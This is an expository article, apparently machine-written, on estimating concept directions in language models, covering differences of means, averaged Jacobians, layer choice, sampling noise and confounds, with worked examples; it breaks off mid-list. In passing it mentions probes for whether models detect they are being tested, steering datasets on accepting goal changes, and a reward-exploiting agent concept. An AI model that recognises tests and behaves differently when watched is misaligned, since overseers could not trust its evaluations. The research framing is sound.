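# Estimating concept directions in language models: differences of means, averaged Jacobians and layer bands

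## What is a concept direction, and how can it be estimated?

A concept direction is a vector, or list of numbers, that researchers take to represent a concept inside a language model. The concept can be a thing such as a spider, a property of a text such as its language or truth, or a behaviour such as refusing a request. Researchers use these vectors to read what a model represents partway through its processing and to change what it writes. The vectors aren't labelled in the model, so researchers have to estimate them. Two common estimators use different measurements. One takes the model's average internal state on examples with the concept and subtracts its average on examples without it. The other averages gradients, which measure how small changes in the internal state alter the output. If both estimators give the same vector, that may be good evidence that the model represents the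 concept with that vector, or it may only reflect a flaw the estimators share.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer takes as input and adds to. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one position. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". One activation for this prompt is the vector at the word "is" halfway up the stack.

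After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the product gives each token a score. The token with the highest score, here "8", is the model's top prediction for the next token. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but a model that works out the answer must represent a spider in some form at an intermediate step. Concept directions are meant to show where and in what form it does so.

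### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

Researchers call the underlying idea the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form, in which an activation h is a sum of concept vectors:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

On the example prompt, the activation at "is" would contain a spider vector, a vector for counting, one for English, and so on. The idea comes from older work on word vectors, where adding a "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Such analogies are less reliable than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of them and under 30% on a larger one.

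The same survey counts 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, only five of them from before 2023, and a substantial fraction assume that the hypothesis holds. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, is false because some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute because any counterexample can count as one of the other features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. A model trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers applied to its activations distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

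### Three claims about one vector

A researcher who says that a vector v represents spiders may mean only that v distinguishes prompts about spiders from other prompts. She can check this by taking the dot product of each activation with v and seeing whether prompts about spiders score higher than the rest.

She may also mean that adding v changes the output. Steering means adding a multiple of v to a model's activations as it runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, steered LLaMA-2 models with a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They added it on false statements and subtracted it on true ones, then scored how far the model's probabilities shifted between the answers TRUE and FALSE. The scores were 0.85 and 0.97, and *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduced them closely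 at 0.88 and 0.98. A direction that classifies statements accurately may not steer the model well. Marks and Tegmark found that several ways of fitting a direction classified statements about equally well, but the difference of means had the larger effect on the model's answers.

The hardest claim to establish is that the model uses v in its ordinary processing. Steering alone cannot establish this, because adding a large vector may push the activation to values it never reaches on its own and change the output in an unusual way. A better test is to change what the activation already contains. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along v; for a v of length one, h becomes h − (v·h)v. Researchers can also swap one direction for another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the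 model's top answer to the example prompt from "8" to "6".

In a further experiment in that paper, the model received Spanish passages with four kinds of task, and the word "Spanish" was readable from its activations in all four. The experimenters then exchanged the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The direction was present in both tasks, but the model depended on it only for the first. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a representation forms, which a classifier can show, and whether the model uses it, which takes an intervention to show. However, their "use" covers both steering and exchange, which are not equally strong evidence about ordinary processing.

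### The difference of means

The first estimator needs two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without. At layer l the researcher records an activation for each prompt, averages within each set and subtracts:

dₗ = (average of h at layer l over prompts with the concept) − (average of h at layer l over prompts without it)

This method leaves several choices open. Researchers can take the activation from the last token or average it over all the tokens of a response. *Selective Steering* (2026) scales dₗ to length one, while *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) scales it to the typical size of an activation.

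The comparison set matters more. Venhoff and colleagues wanted directions for reasoning habits such as backtracking, which have no neat opposite, so they subtracted the average over the full dataset. In the simplest case, if a share s of the dataset has the concept, the result is (1 − s) times the ordinary difference, which is a shorter vector that points the same way. For the unspoken spider, the 2026 Claude paper averaged activations over prompts that imply the animal through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts in its set.

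The sum of concept vectors shows why subtraction should work. Let every prompt in the first set contain the spider concept and none in the second, and let any other concept j occur in a share pⱼ of the first set and qⱼ of the second. Then

dₗ = c(spider) + Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) cⱼ

Whatever is equally common in both sets cancels. Whatever is not stays in the estimate.

### The gradient answers a different question

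A difference of means describes how activations differ between two kinds of input. A gradient describes how small changes to one activation affect a chosen output, such as the score for "8". It gives the direction in which changing the activation would raise that score fastest. This method requires someone to choose the output, but it doesn't require examples with and without the concept. Computing the gradient for every coordinate of a later vector and stacking the results gives a matrix called the Jacobian.

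Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, brought the two kinds of measurement together. They took a concept vector v from examples, and multiplied it by the gradient of an output score to get the sensitivity of that output to the concept:

sensitivity = gradient · v

An invented example with two coordinates shows how a difference of means can differ from a gradient. Suppose the difference of means is (4, 3) and the gradient of the score for "8" is (0, 2). Adding the difference of means raises the score by about 4×0 + 3×2 = 6. The first coordinate, where the spider prompts stand out most, has no effect on this score. The estimate is accurate only if the model's response is close to linear, because a gradient describes tiny changes and a steering vector is rarely tiny.

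The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means that they point almost the same way, and a value near 0 means that they are almost perpendicular (*VIAS*, 2026). For the two vectors above, it is 6/(5×2) = 0.6. Cosine similarity alone does not show whether steering with a vector will work. In a study of steering vectors meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 among vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B, although those vectors did not change the model's behaviour. In Gemma-3 12B, one vector pointed in a very different direction from the others, but its effect still carried over to a second benchmark.

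Comparing directions also involves covariance. Two coordinates have a positive covariance if they tend to rise and fall together across examples, and the covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair. Marks and Tegmark multiply their difference of means by the inverse of that matrix when they classify new statements from the same source as the original ones. This whitening tilts the vector away from unrelated features that would interfere with the classification. The tilted vector can classify examples better but represent the concept less accurately. They raise the same problem with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier. If another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, the fitted direction tilts away from that feature and therefore away from the truth direction.

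### Sampling noise and systematic error

Any average over a finite set of prompts varies with the choice of prompts. That variation is sampling noise, and it shrinks as independent examples accumulate. Systematic error stays put however many examples there are. Suppose that the spider concept raises one coordinate by 1.0, that the spider prompts are also longer than the comparison prompts, and that the extra length raises the same coordinate by 0.5. Individual activations scatter around their group's average with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates then centre on the following values, with their standard errors:

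- 50 prompts per group: 1.5 ± 0.4
- 5,000 prompts per group: 1.5 ± 0.04

The correct answer is 1.0 in both cases. With 50 prompts, 1.0 is well within the range that chance allows, so a careful researcher would not rule it out. With 5,000, it is more than twelve standard errors from the estimate, so she would reject it with great confidence. In the formula for dₗ, noise is the part of pⱼ − qⱼ due to chance, and systematic error is the part built into the two sets.

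Averaging over many samples removes variation unrelated to which set a sample belongs to, but it does not remove differences between the sets, such as prompt length in the example above. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) blurs this distinction by stating that averaging washes out variation unrelated to the behaviour. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove that the variance of several estimators, including the difference of means, falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of randomly drawn comparison examples. They also cite earlier work in which two datasets for the same concept produced vectors with low cosine similarity, a problem that increasing N does not fix.

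Kim and colleagues recognized that even a random set of pictures yields a "concept" vector. They therefore refitted the vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random examples and kept only concepts with consistent results. This filters out chance results, but it would miss a flaw in the concept pictures, because the flaw would recur in every run. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEO pictures showed many suits and ties.

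### From image classifiers to the Jacobian lens

Kim and colleagues estimated concept directions in image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept from random pictures, and called the vector perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector.

Differences of activations became a tool for steering language models in 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result during generation. This single pair of prompts changed the continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult into a declaration of love. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. The difference of means has since become a default. For example, *Creating Steering Vectors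 via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews several alternatives and chooses it because it is simpler and well supported. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) credits Marks and Tegmark with its theoretical grounding, though their support for it is mostly experimental.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the current form of the averaged gradient, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. The lens averages Jacobians over many prompts and combines them with the unembedding matrix to give one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The spider and ant directions in the exchange described above came from this lens.

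### Why the layer matters

Both estimators give a separate vector at every layer, and these vectors can point in different directions. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that does so for the negations of those statements. They found that the two directions are opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later layers, and aligned in still later ones. A truth direction estimated from the early layers would therefore have the wrong sign for half of the statements.

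A layer band is a run of consecutive layers in which a direction, or a function such as multi-step inference, is present or effective. A readout from outside the band can be meaningless and still look like an answer, and whether an edit to the activations works depends on the layer where it is made. Turner and colleagues injected a "weddings" vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL. The effect was present from the first layer, grew until layer 6, and then declined. At layer 6, over 90% of completions took up the topic, against about 2% without the vector. Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 12 for one 8-billion-parameter model and layers 24 to 29 for a 14-billion-parameter one. They deliberately avoided early layers, where the vectors mostly tracked individual tokens.

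Researchers usually report a difference of means as a single vector from one layer, and *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) examines what the surrounding layers could add. Theory gives little guidance on this question. Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical arguments for linear directions cover only the last layer, while experiments repeatedly find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch. The Jacobian lens paper places its band of readable, abstract content between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. It acknowledges that most of its measurements of that band come from the lens itself, so the early layers could appear empty because the lens fails to resolve what is there.

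## How much sampling noise does a difference of means contain?

The one-coordinate example above had a standard error of 0.4 with 50 prompts per group. A real activation has thousands of coordinates, each with some error. Even when each error is small, together they can make the estimated difference of means point well away from the true one, which we would get from unlimited examples of the same kind.

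### The size of the error

Suppose a researcher draws n activations with the concept and m without it, all independently, and both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ. Take one coordinate with variance σ². The average of n independent values has variance σ²/n, and the average of m values has variance σ²/m. The two averages are independent, so their difference has variance σ²/n + σ²/m. The squared length of the whole error vector is the sum of the squared errors in its coordinates, and its expected value is therefore the sum of these variances:

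expected squared error = tr(Σ)(1/n + 1/m)

The trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. If the groups have different covariance matrices, the formula becomes tr(Σ₁)/n + tr(Σ₂)/m.

An error of a given size matters more if the true difference d is short. Let r be the expected squared error divided by the squared length of d:

r = tr(Σ)(1/n + 1/m) / ‖d‖²

Suppose tr(Σ) is 25 and the true difference has length 1. With 50 examples per group, r = 25 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 1, so the error is typically as long as the true difference. If the variance and the true difference are both spread evenly over the model's 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate of the true difference is about 0.016 in size, and the standard error of its estimate is also about 0.016.

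### From error to angle

The estimate is d + e, where d is the true difference and e is the error. If e is spread over many directions, it is almost perpendicular to d, because only a tiny part of it can lie along any one direction. Its squared length is also close to the expected value, because it is a sum of many small contributions. So d and e approximately form the two shorter sides of a right triangle, with the estimate as the hypotenuse. The estimate's length is about ‖d‖√(1+r), and its cosine with d is about 1/√(1+r).

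A second estimate from fresh examples has its own error, which is almost perpendicular to both d and e. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖d‖², and dividing by their lengths gives a cosine of about 1/(1+r). In the example:

- 50 examples per group: r = 1, cosine with the truth 0.71, cosine between two estimates 0.50
- 500 examples per group: r = 0.1, cosine with the truth 0.95, cosine between two estimates 0.91

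The cosine between two independent estimates is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the true direction, so it understates how accurate each estimate is. Still, reaching a cosine of 0.99 with the true direction would take about 2,500 examples per group.

Noise also makes the estimate too long. With 50 examples per group, its length is about 1.4 instead of 1, and it would be about 1 even if the two groups didn't differ. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, observed the corresponding pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. As they added examples, the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank, while steering improved.

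### When the approximation fails

These cosine formulas require the error to be spread over many directions. Suppose instead that all the variance in the example lies along one direction perpendicular to d. With 50 examples per group, r is still 1, but the error is now a single number z with a standard deviation of 1. If z is near 0, the estimate is almost perfect, and if z is 2, its cosine with the truth is 0.45. The formulas predict a cosine of 0.50 between two estimates, but the actual cosine is 0 if one has z = 1 and the other has z = −1. If both have z = 1, the cosine between them is 1, although each has a cosine of only 0.71 with the truth.

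If the variance lies along d, the error changes only the length of the estimate, unless it is large enough to reverse the sign. In the example, a normally distributed error would reverse the sign about 16% of the time.

One way to check for this problem is to compute an effective number of dimensions, k = tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), which equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance. For normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of the squared length of e is about √(2/k) times its expected value. That is 4% of the expected value for k = 1,000 but 63% for k = 5. The expected squared error is correct in both cases, but when k is small, the squared error of a single estimate can be far from it.

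The error formula fails if the examples aren't independent. Bas and Novak combined five instructions that elicit a behaviour with 20 questions each, and did the same with five opposing instructions. This gives 100 examples per group but only five instructions. If 20% of the variance comes from the instruction and the rest is independent, the squared error of each group's average is tr(Σ)(0.2/5 + 0.8/100), almost five times the value for 100 independent examples. More questions per instruction would hardly reduce this error, because most of it comes from the instructions.

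### Matched pairs

Researchers can reduce noise by using the same prompts in both groups. A question can appear once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. Whatever the question contributes equally to both activations cancels in the subtraction. For n matched pairs, the expected squared error is

2 tr(Σ)(1 − ρ)/n

where ρ is the share of the variance that the two members of a pair have in common. If ρ is 0.8 in the example, 50 pairs give r = 0.2, which would otherwise take 250 independent examples per group.

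The gain comes from the choice of prompts, not from subtracting pair by pair. Braun (2026) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the vector is the same however the activations are paired, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing does matter for estimating the noise, since treating these 50 pairs as two independent groups would overestimate the squared error fivefold.

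### A fixed set of concept examples

Labelled examples of a concept are often scarce, while comparison examples are very easy to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau report that one widely used image collection has about 50 examples per concept on average. They therefore study what happens when the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random comparison examples, N, grows.

For the difference of means, the variance is exactly tr(Σ)/N, where Σ is the covariance of the comparison examples. The proof requires only independent draws and finite variances. The result for logistic regression requires stronger assumptions. The comparison examples must surround the average concept example on every side and rarely take extreme values, and the fitted vector and its rescaled intercept must converge to fixed limits as N grows. Under these assumptions, the variance falls as 1/N. Since the fitted vector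 is assumed to converge, the theorem establishes only how fast it does so.

Holding the concept examples fixed removes the term tr(Σ)/n from the variance, but the estimate still contains the error from sampling those examples. In the running example with 50 concept examples, adding comparison examples cannot bring r below 25/50 = 0.5. The table compares each estimate with the truth and with a second estimate that uses the same concept examples and new comparison examples.

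| Comparison examples | r | Cosine with the truth | Cosine between two such estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.505 | 0.82 | 0.997 |

With 5,000 comparison examples, the result is almost perfectly repeatable, yet its cosine with the true direction is only 0.82. The repeated runs that Kim and colleagues recommend also miss this error, because they change only the random examples. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau vary the number of concept examples and find that larger sets generally give more stable vectors, but they warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

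Their main experiments cover four types of data:

- images, with concepts such as stripes and dots
- tables of personal data for predicting income, with sex as the concept
- film reviews, with groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts
- images combined with text

For each value of N from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors from different random samples, added up the variances of the coordinates, and repeated this ten times. The total variance fell roughly as 1/N in all four settings, and the difference of means followed this trend most closely.

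The other estimators fit the rule less well than this summary suggests. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is a floor that adding comparison examples doesn't lower. For one layer of an image classifier, the fit was 7.24/N + 0.01 for the difference of means and 3.01/N + 0.49 for a linear classifier trained with hinge loss, the default in the original software. At N = 300, the floor makes up about 98% of the fitted variance for the hinge-loss classifier and under a third for the difference of means. Randomness in training the classifier may explain its floor. A difference of means has no training step, which is a practical argument for using it.

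### Why a stable direction can give an unstable score

Kim and colleagues used their concept vectors to compute a TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score, the share of pictures of a class, such as zebras, that have a positive sensitivity to a concept, such as stripes. The sensitivity is the directional derivative along the concept vector v, gradient · v. A score near 1 means that stripes consistently push the classifier towards "zebra", and a score of 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect.

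The variances of the vector and of each sensitivity fall as 1/N, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often levels off. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, and if a picture's true sensitivity is zero, its estimated sign stays random however small the error becomes. When the true sensitivity is close to zero, the sign stabilizes only once the error is small compared with that sensitivity.

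These random signs don't average out across pictures, because all the pictures share one estimated vector. Suppose 40 of 100 zebra pictures have clearly positive sensitivities, 20 have clearly negative ones, and 40 are borderline. If a small error in the vector gives all the borderline pictures the same sign, the score can be 0.4 in one run and 0.8 in the next.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over s independent runs, which reduces its variance as 1/s. When they divided 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs, the average score was more stable with more runs. For a stable vector, they instead recommend computing a single difference of means with as many comparison examples as possible. Averaging makes the score repeatable, but the sensitivities of borderline pictures still have no clear sign. Reporting the sensitivities themselves, with their standard errors,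 would show this uncertainty.

### Does noise explain unreliable steering?

Sampling noise is an obvious possible cause when a steering vector fails. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one trait or attitude of an AI assistant, such as willingness to accept changes to its goals. They estimated a vector for each dataset from 250 matched pairs at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat. They then added the vector to the model's activations on 500 other questions and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer that shows the behaviour. The average shift was in the intended direction, but the preference shifted the other way on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

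High alignment and clear class separation in a dataset's training activations predicted larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Alignment is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. To measure class separation, Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto that vector and divided the distance between the two group averages by the typical standard deviation within a group.

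Alignment is closely related to r, because a single pair is an estimate with n = 1 and its cosine with the truth is lower when the noise is greater. Braun's thesis, an extended version of the study, reports that the difference for a single pair was typically about twice as long as the final vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. By the right-angled triangle, r for one pair is therefore about 2² − 1 = 3 in the most steerable datasets and at least 4² − 1 = 15 in the least steerable. With 250 pairs, r falls to 0.012 for a ratio of 2 and 0.06 for a ratio of 4, so the cosines with the truth are about 0.99 and 0.97.

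The datasets that steered badly were therefore noisier, but too little noise remained after averaging to explain why up to half of their questions shifted the wrong way. The vectors were fairly accurate estimates of an average that described individual examples poorly. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. They also added each vector at its natural length. Poorly aligned differences partly cancel when averaged and leave a shorter vector, so these datasets received a weaker push. This may explain part of the difference in effect size, but it does not readily explain the reversals.

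In the thesis, Braun also measured directly how quickly the vectors converge, by drawing 25 random subsets of each size from 500 pairs and comparing their vectors with the vector from all 500. Most datasets reached a cosine above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, and the more steerable datasets converged faster. Because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, the cosine would reach exactly 1 at 500 pairs however noisy the data were. At 100 pairs, this overlap makes little difference. For a dataset with a length ratio of 4, the formulas give a cosine of 0.95 with the 500-pair vector and 0.93 with the true vector.

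All of this evidence comes from one model, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports a similar relationship in six newer models across 38 datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai divided the squared length of the difference of means by the summed traces of the two covariance matrices. For two independent groups of size n, this signal-to-noise ratio estimates 1/(nr). Its correlation with steering success was 0.76, or 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or the layer.

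In synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio also had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimate and the true direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that the ratio predicts steering success because it indicates how well the vector recovers the true direction, but they acknowledge that a third variable could drive both recovery and steering success. The synthetic result is close to what the formula 1/√(1+r) implies for any fixed n, so it doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in real models.

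Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours, the raw separation between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.045 with steering success. They did not divide the separation by the spread within each group, and a large separation can still be small compared with the noise. They also used an AI judge to score written responses, whereas the other studies measured preferences between fixed answers, so the lack of scaling may not be the only reason their result differs.

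### Split halves and bootstrapping

A researcher doesn't know the true difference, but she can estimate the noise from her own data. In a split-half check she divides each group at random into two halves, computes a vector from each, and takes their cosine, c. Each half has half the examples and therefore twice the value of r, so c is about 1/(1+2r). Solving for r gives the cosine between the full estimate and the truth:

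√(2c/(1+c))

In the running example, with 50 examples per group, the estimates from the two halves have a cosine c of only about 0.33, and the formula correctly returns 0.71 for the full estimate. One split can be misleading, so she should average c over many splits. Matched pairs have to stay in the same half, and so do examples that share a template or an instruction. Otherwise the halves aren't independent, and c will be too high.

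Bootstrapping keeps the full sample size. The researcher draws n examples from the concept group and m from the comparison group with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She then recomputes the vector, and repeats the process a few hundred times. The average squared distance between the new vectors and the original estimates the original's expected squared error. For a difference of means, she can also estimate this error directly from the sample covariances, but bootstrapping also works for estimators without a simple formula, such as averaged gradients.

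The cosines between bootstrap vectors are less reliable than the distances, because every resample contains the noise of the original sample. With r = 1, two bootstrap vectors have a cosine of about 0.67, while two independent estimates would have a cosine of 0.50. With r = 0.1 the bias nearly disappears, with a cosine of 0.92 for bootstrap vectors and 0.91 for independent estimates.

Bootstrapping can also show whether two datasets give different directions or only noisy versions of the same one. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this comparison for a classifier that detects malicious instructions hidden in text. The paper refits the classifier on 200 resamples of each dataset, then compares the cosines between refits on the same dataset with those between refits on different datasets. A separate bootstrap keeps the classifiers fixed and resamples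 the test examples, which measures uncertainty in the performance score, not the stability of the direction.

Split halves and bootstrapping cannot detect an error that all the examples share. Braun and colleagues estimated vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats, which differed in whether the prompt included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Within one format, vectors estimated from 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99 with each other, though some of that agreement may come from overlapping samples. Between formats, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Each of these vectors would have passed either check, even though another format gives a very different one.

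High stability did not make a vector better at steering either. In Braun's thesis, ten pairs were enough on most datasets for two formats with an instruction and no answer to produce vectors with a cosine above 0.95 to the reference vector, yet no format steered clearly better than the rest. Vectors computed from confounded examples, such as the longer spider prompts described earlier, also pass these checks, because both halves of the data contain the confound.

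## Why can a precise difference of means still be the wrong direction?

If the two groups of prompts differ in anything besides the concept, even a difference of means without sampling noise is the wrong vector.

### What a larger sample converges to

The earlier sum of concept vectors covered features that are either present or absent. To include features that vary by degree, such as length, let aⱼ be the average amount of each other feature j in the concept group minus its average amount in the comparison group. Then

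estimate = c + Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ + e

where c is the intended concept's contribution, cⱼ is the direction of feature j and e is sampling error. Adding examples shrinks e, but each aⱼ settles at its value in the source of the examples.

Suppose a researcher wants an honesty direction and records activations at the last token of "honest" and "dishonest" prompts. The honest prompts average 30 tokens and the dishonest ones 20. A full stop ends 90% of the honest prompts and 30% of the dishonest ones. Suppose also that honesty, length and a final full stop have perpendicular directions, and that an activation moves by 1 for honesty, 0.05 for each extra token and 2 for a full stop. The true mean difference then has three parts:

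- honesty: 1
- length: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5
- final token: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

Its length is √(1² + 0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.64, so its cosine with the honesty direction is 1/1.64 = 0.61. With the same total variance as before, tr(Σ) = 25, more data has the following effect:

| Examples per group | Cosine with honesty | Cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.996 |

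Testing the vector on held-out prompts from the same source wouldn't expose the problem either. The group averages are 1.64 apart along the confounded vector and only 1 apart along the honesty direction, so the confounds may even improve the classification. If new prompts have equal lengths and the full-stop pattern is reversed, with full stops ending 90% of the dishonest prompts and 30% of the honest ones, the honest group's average score minus the dishonest group's is (1 − 1.2²)/1.64 = −0.27, so the dishonest prompts score higher on average.

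### Wording and format

The two groups often come from different sources, which differ in layout as well as in the concept. For example, to check whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use, researchers have trained probes (classifiers applied to activations) on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the two sets matched for length. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

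When the training data included both contexts in both layouts, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. However, all the conversational "test" prompts came from one dialogue dataset and all the ordinary requests from another, and the evaluation used the same datasets. The improved probe may therefore have learned to recognize the datasets. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a similar confound in probes for types of reasoning, where questions in one dataset had two answer choices and those in the others had four. These results are for trained classifiers, but a difference of means on the same data would also include the layout.

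Changing the format doesn't always change the vector much. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 stories for each concept in 1,036 opposed pairs. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from five prompt formats had average cosines of about 0.92 to 0.97 with each other. Braun and colleagues found much lower cosines, probably because they made larger changes to the prompt itself. Scherbakov and colleagues changed only the text around each story and averaged activations over the story.

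### Topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench and sorted the prompts into five topics. They then estimated vectors from a set with the natural mix of topics and from an equally large set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Each vector was the concept's average activation minus the average of all the class averages.

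With the skewed set, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the topic direction can be at most √(1 − 0.849²) = 0.53. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic component caused the drop.

Xenos and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't need topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which the target class has large activations relative to the other classes. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data. The correction can remove a topic that also varies within the other classes, but not a confound that occurs only in the target class.

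### Token position

An activation at the last token carries information about both that token and the one the model will write next. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that almost always answered "entailment" in a logic test, even when the correct answer was "contradiction". They took the average late-layer activation on items the model got right and subtracted the average on items it got wrong. Almost all the correct answers were on entailment items, so the difference also separated the two labels.

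Steering with this vector made the model get every contradiction right, but it changed the model's answers without improving its reasoning. On entailment items, the same steering cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of 500. Adding the vector only at the token where the model states its label had the full effect on the contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding written reasoning had none.

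Averaging over all the tokens reduces this problem. In the honesty example, with about 25 tokens, it would cut the full stop's contribution from 1.2 to about 0.05. But it would also make the direction depend on the wording of the whole prompt, and weaken the honesty signal if the model represents honesty mainly at the end. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work showing that in image classifiers, too, a concept's direction can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

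### The comparison set

"Honest minus lying" and "honest minus evasive" are different vectors, even when both use the same honest examples. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore define each direction by a pair of opposites, such as an agent that works towards the intended goal and one that exploits the reward system.

Replacing comparison set B with B′ changes every concept's vector by the same amount, the average of B minus the average of B′. Any peculiarity of the comparison set therefore enters every vector that uses it. Suppose two unrelated concepts contribute perpendicular parts of length 1, and their shared comparison set adds a third part, also of length 1 and perpendicular to both. The two vectors then have a cosine of 0.5, and a researcher might conclude that the concepts are related.

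A broad comparison set, such as the full dataset that Venhoff and colleagues use, can leave the concept mixed with other properties. If backtracking is more common on hard problems, the resulting vector will partly represent difficulty.

### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest, especially at the first token. A small difference between the groups can have a large effect on the average. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, and the researcher averages over all tokens. Its average is about 33 in a 30-token prompt and 50 in a 20-token prompt. With the prompt lengths from the honesty example, this coordinate contributes about −17 to the difference, while honesty contributes 1. The vector's cosine with honesty would be at most 0.06.

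The difference vectors for two unrelated concepts with the same length confound would also have a cosine above 0.99, because this one coordinate dominates both vectors. Leaving out the first tokens removes the problem in this example. Scherbakov and colleagues skip the first 50 tokens of each story. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation or whitening also reduces the influence of large coordinates.

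### Function vectors in different formats

Function vectors show that prompt format can dominate an estimate. A function vector makes a model perform a task it would normally infer from examples, such as giving a word's antonym. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted these vectors from four Llama and Qwen models for seven relations between words. They presented each relation in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

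Their method works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. It has four steps:

1. Give the model intact examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Give it corrupted examples, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", which no longer show the relation.
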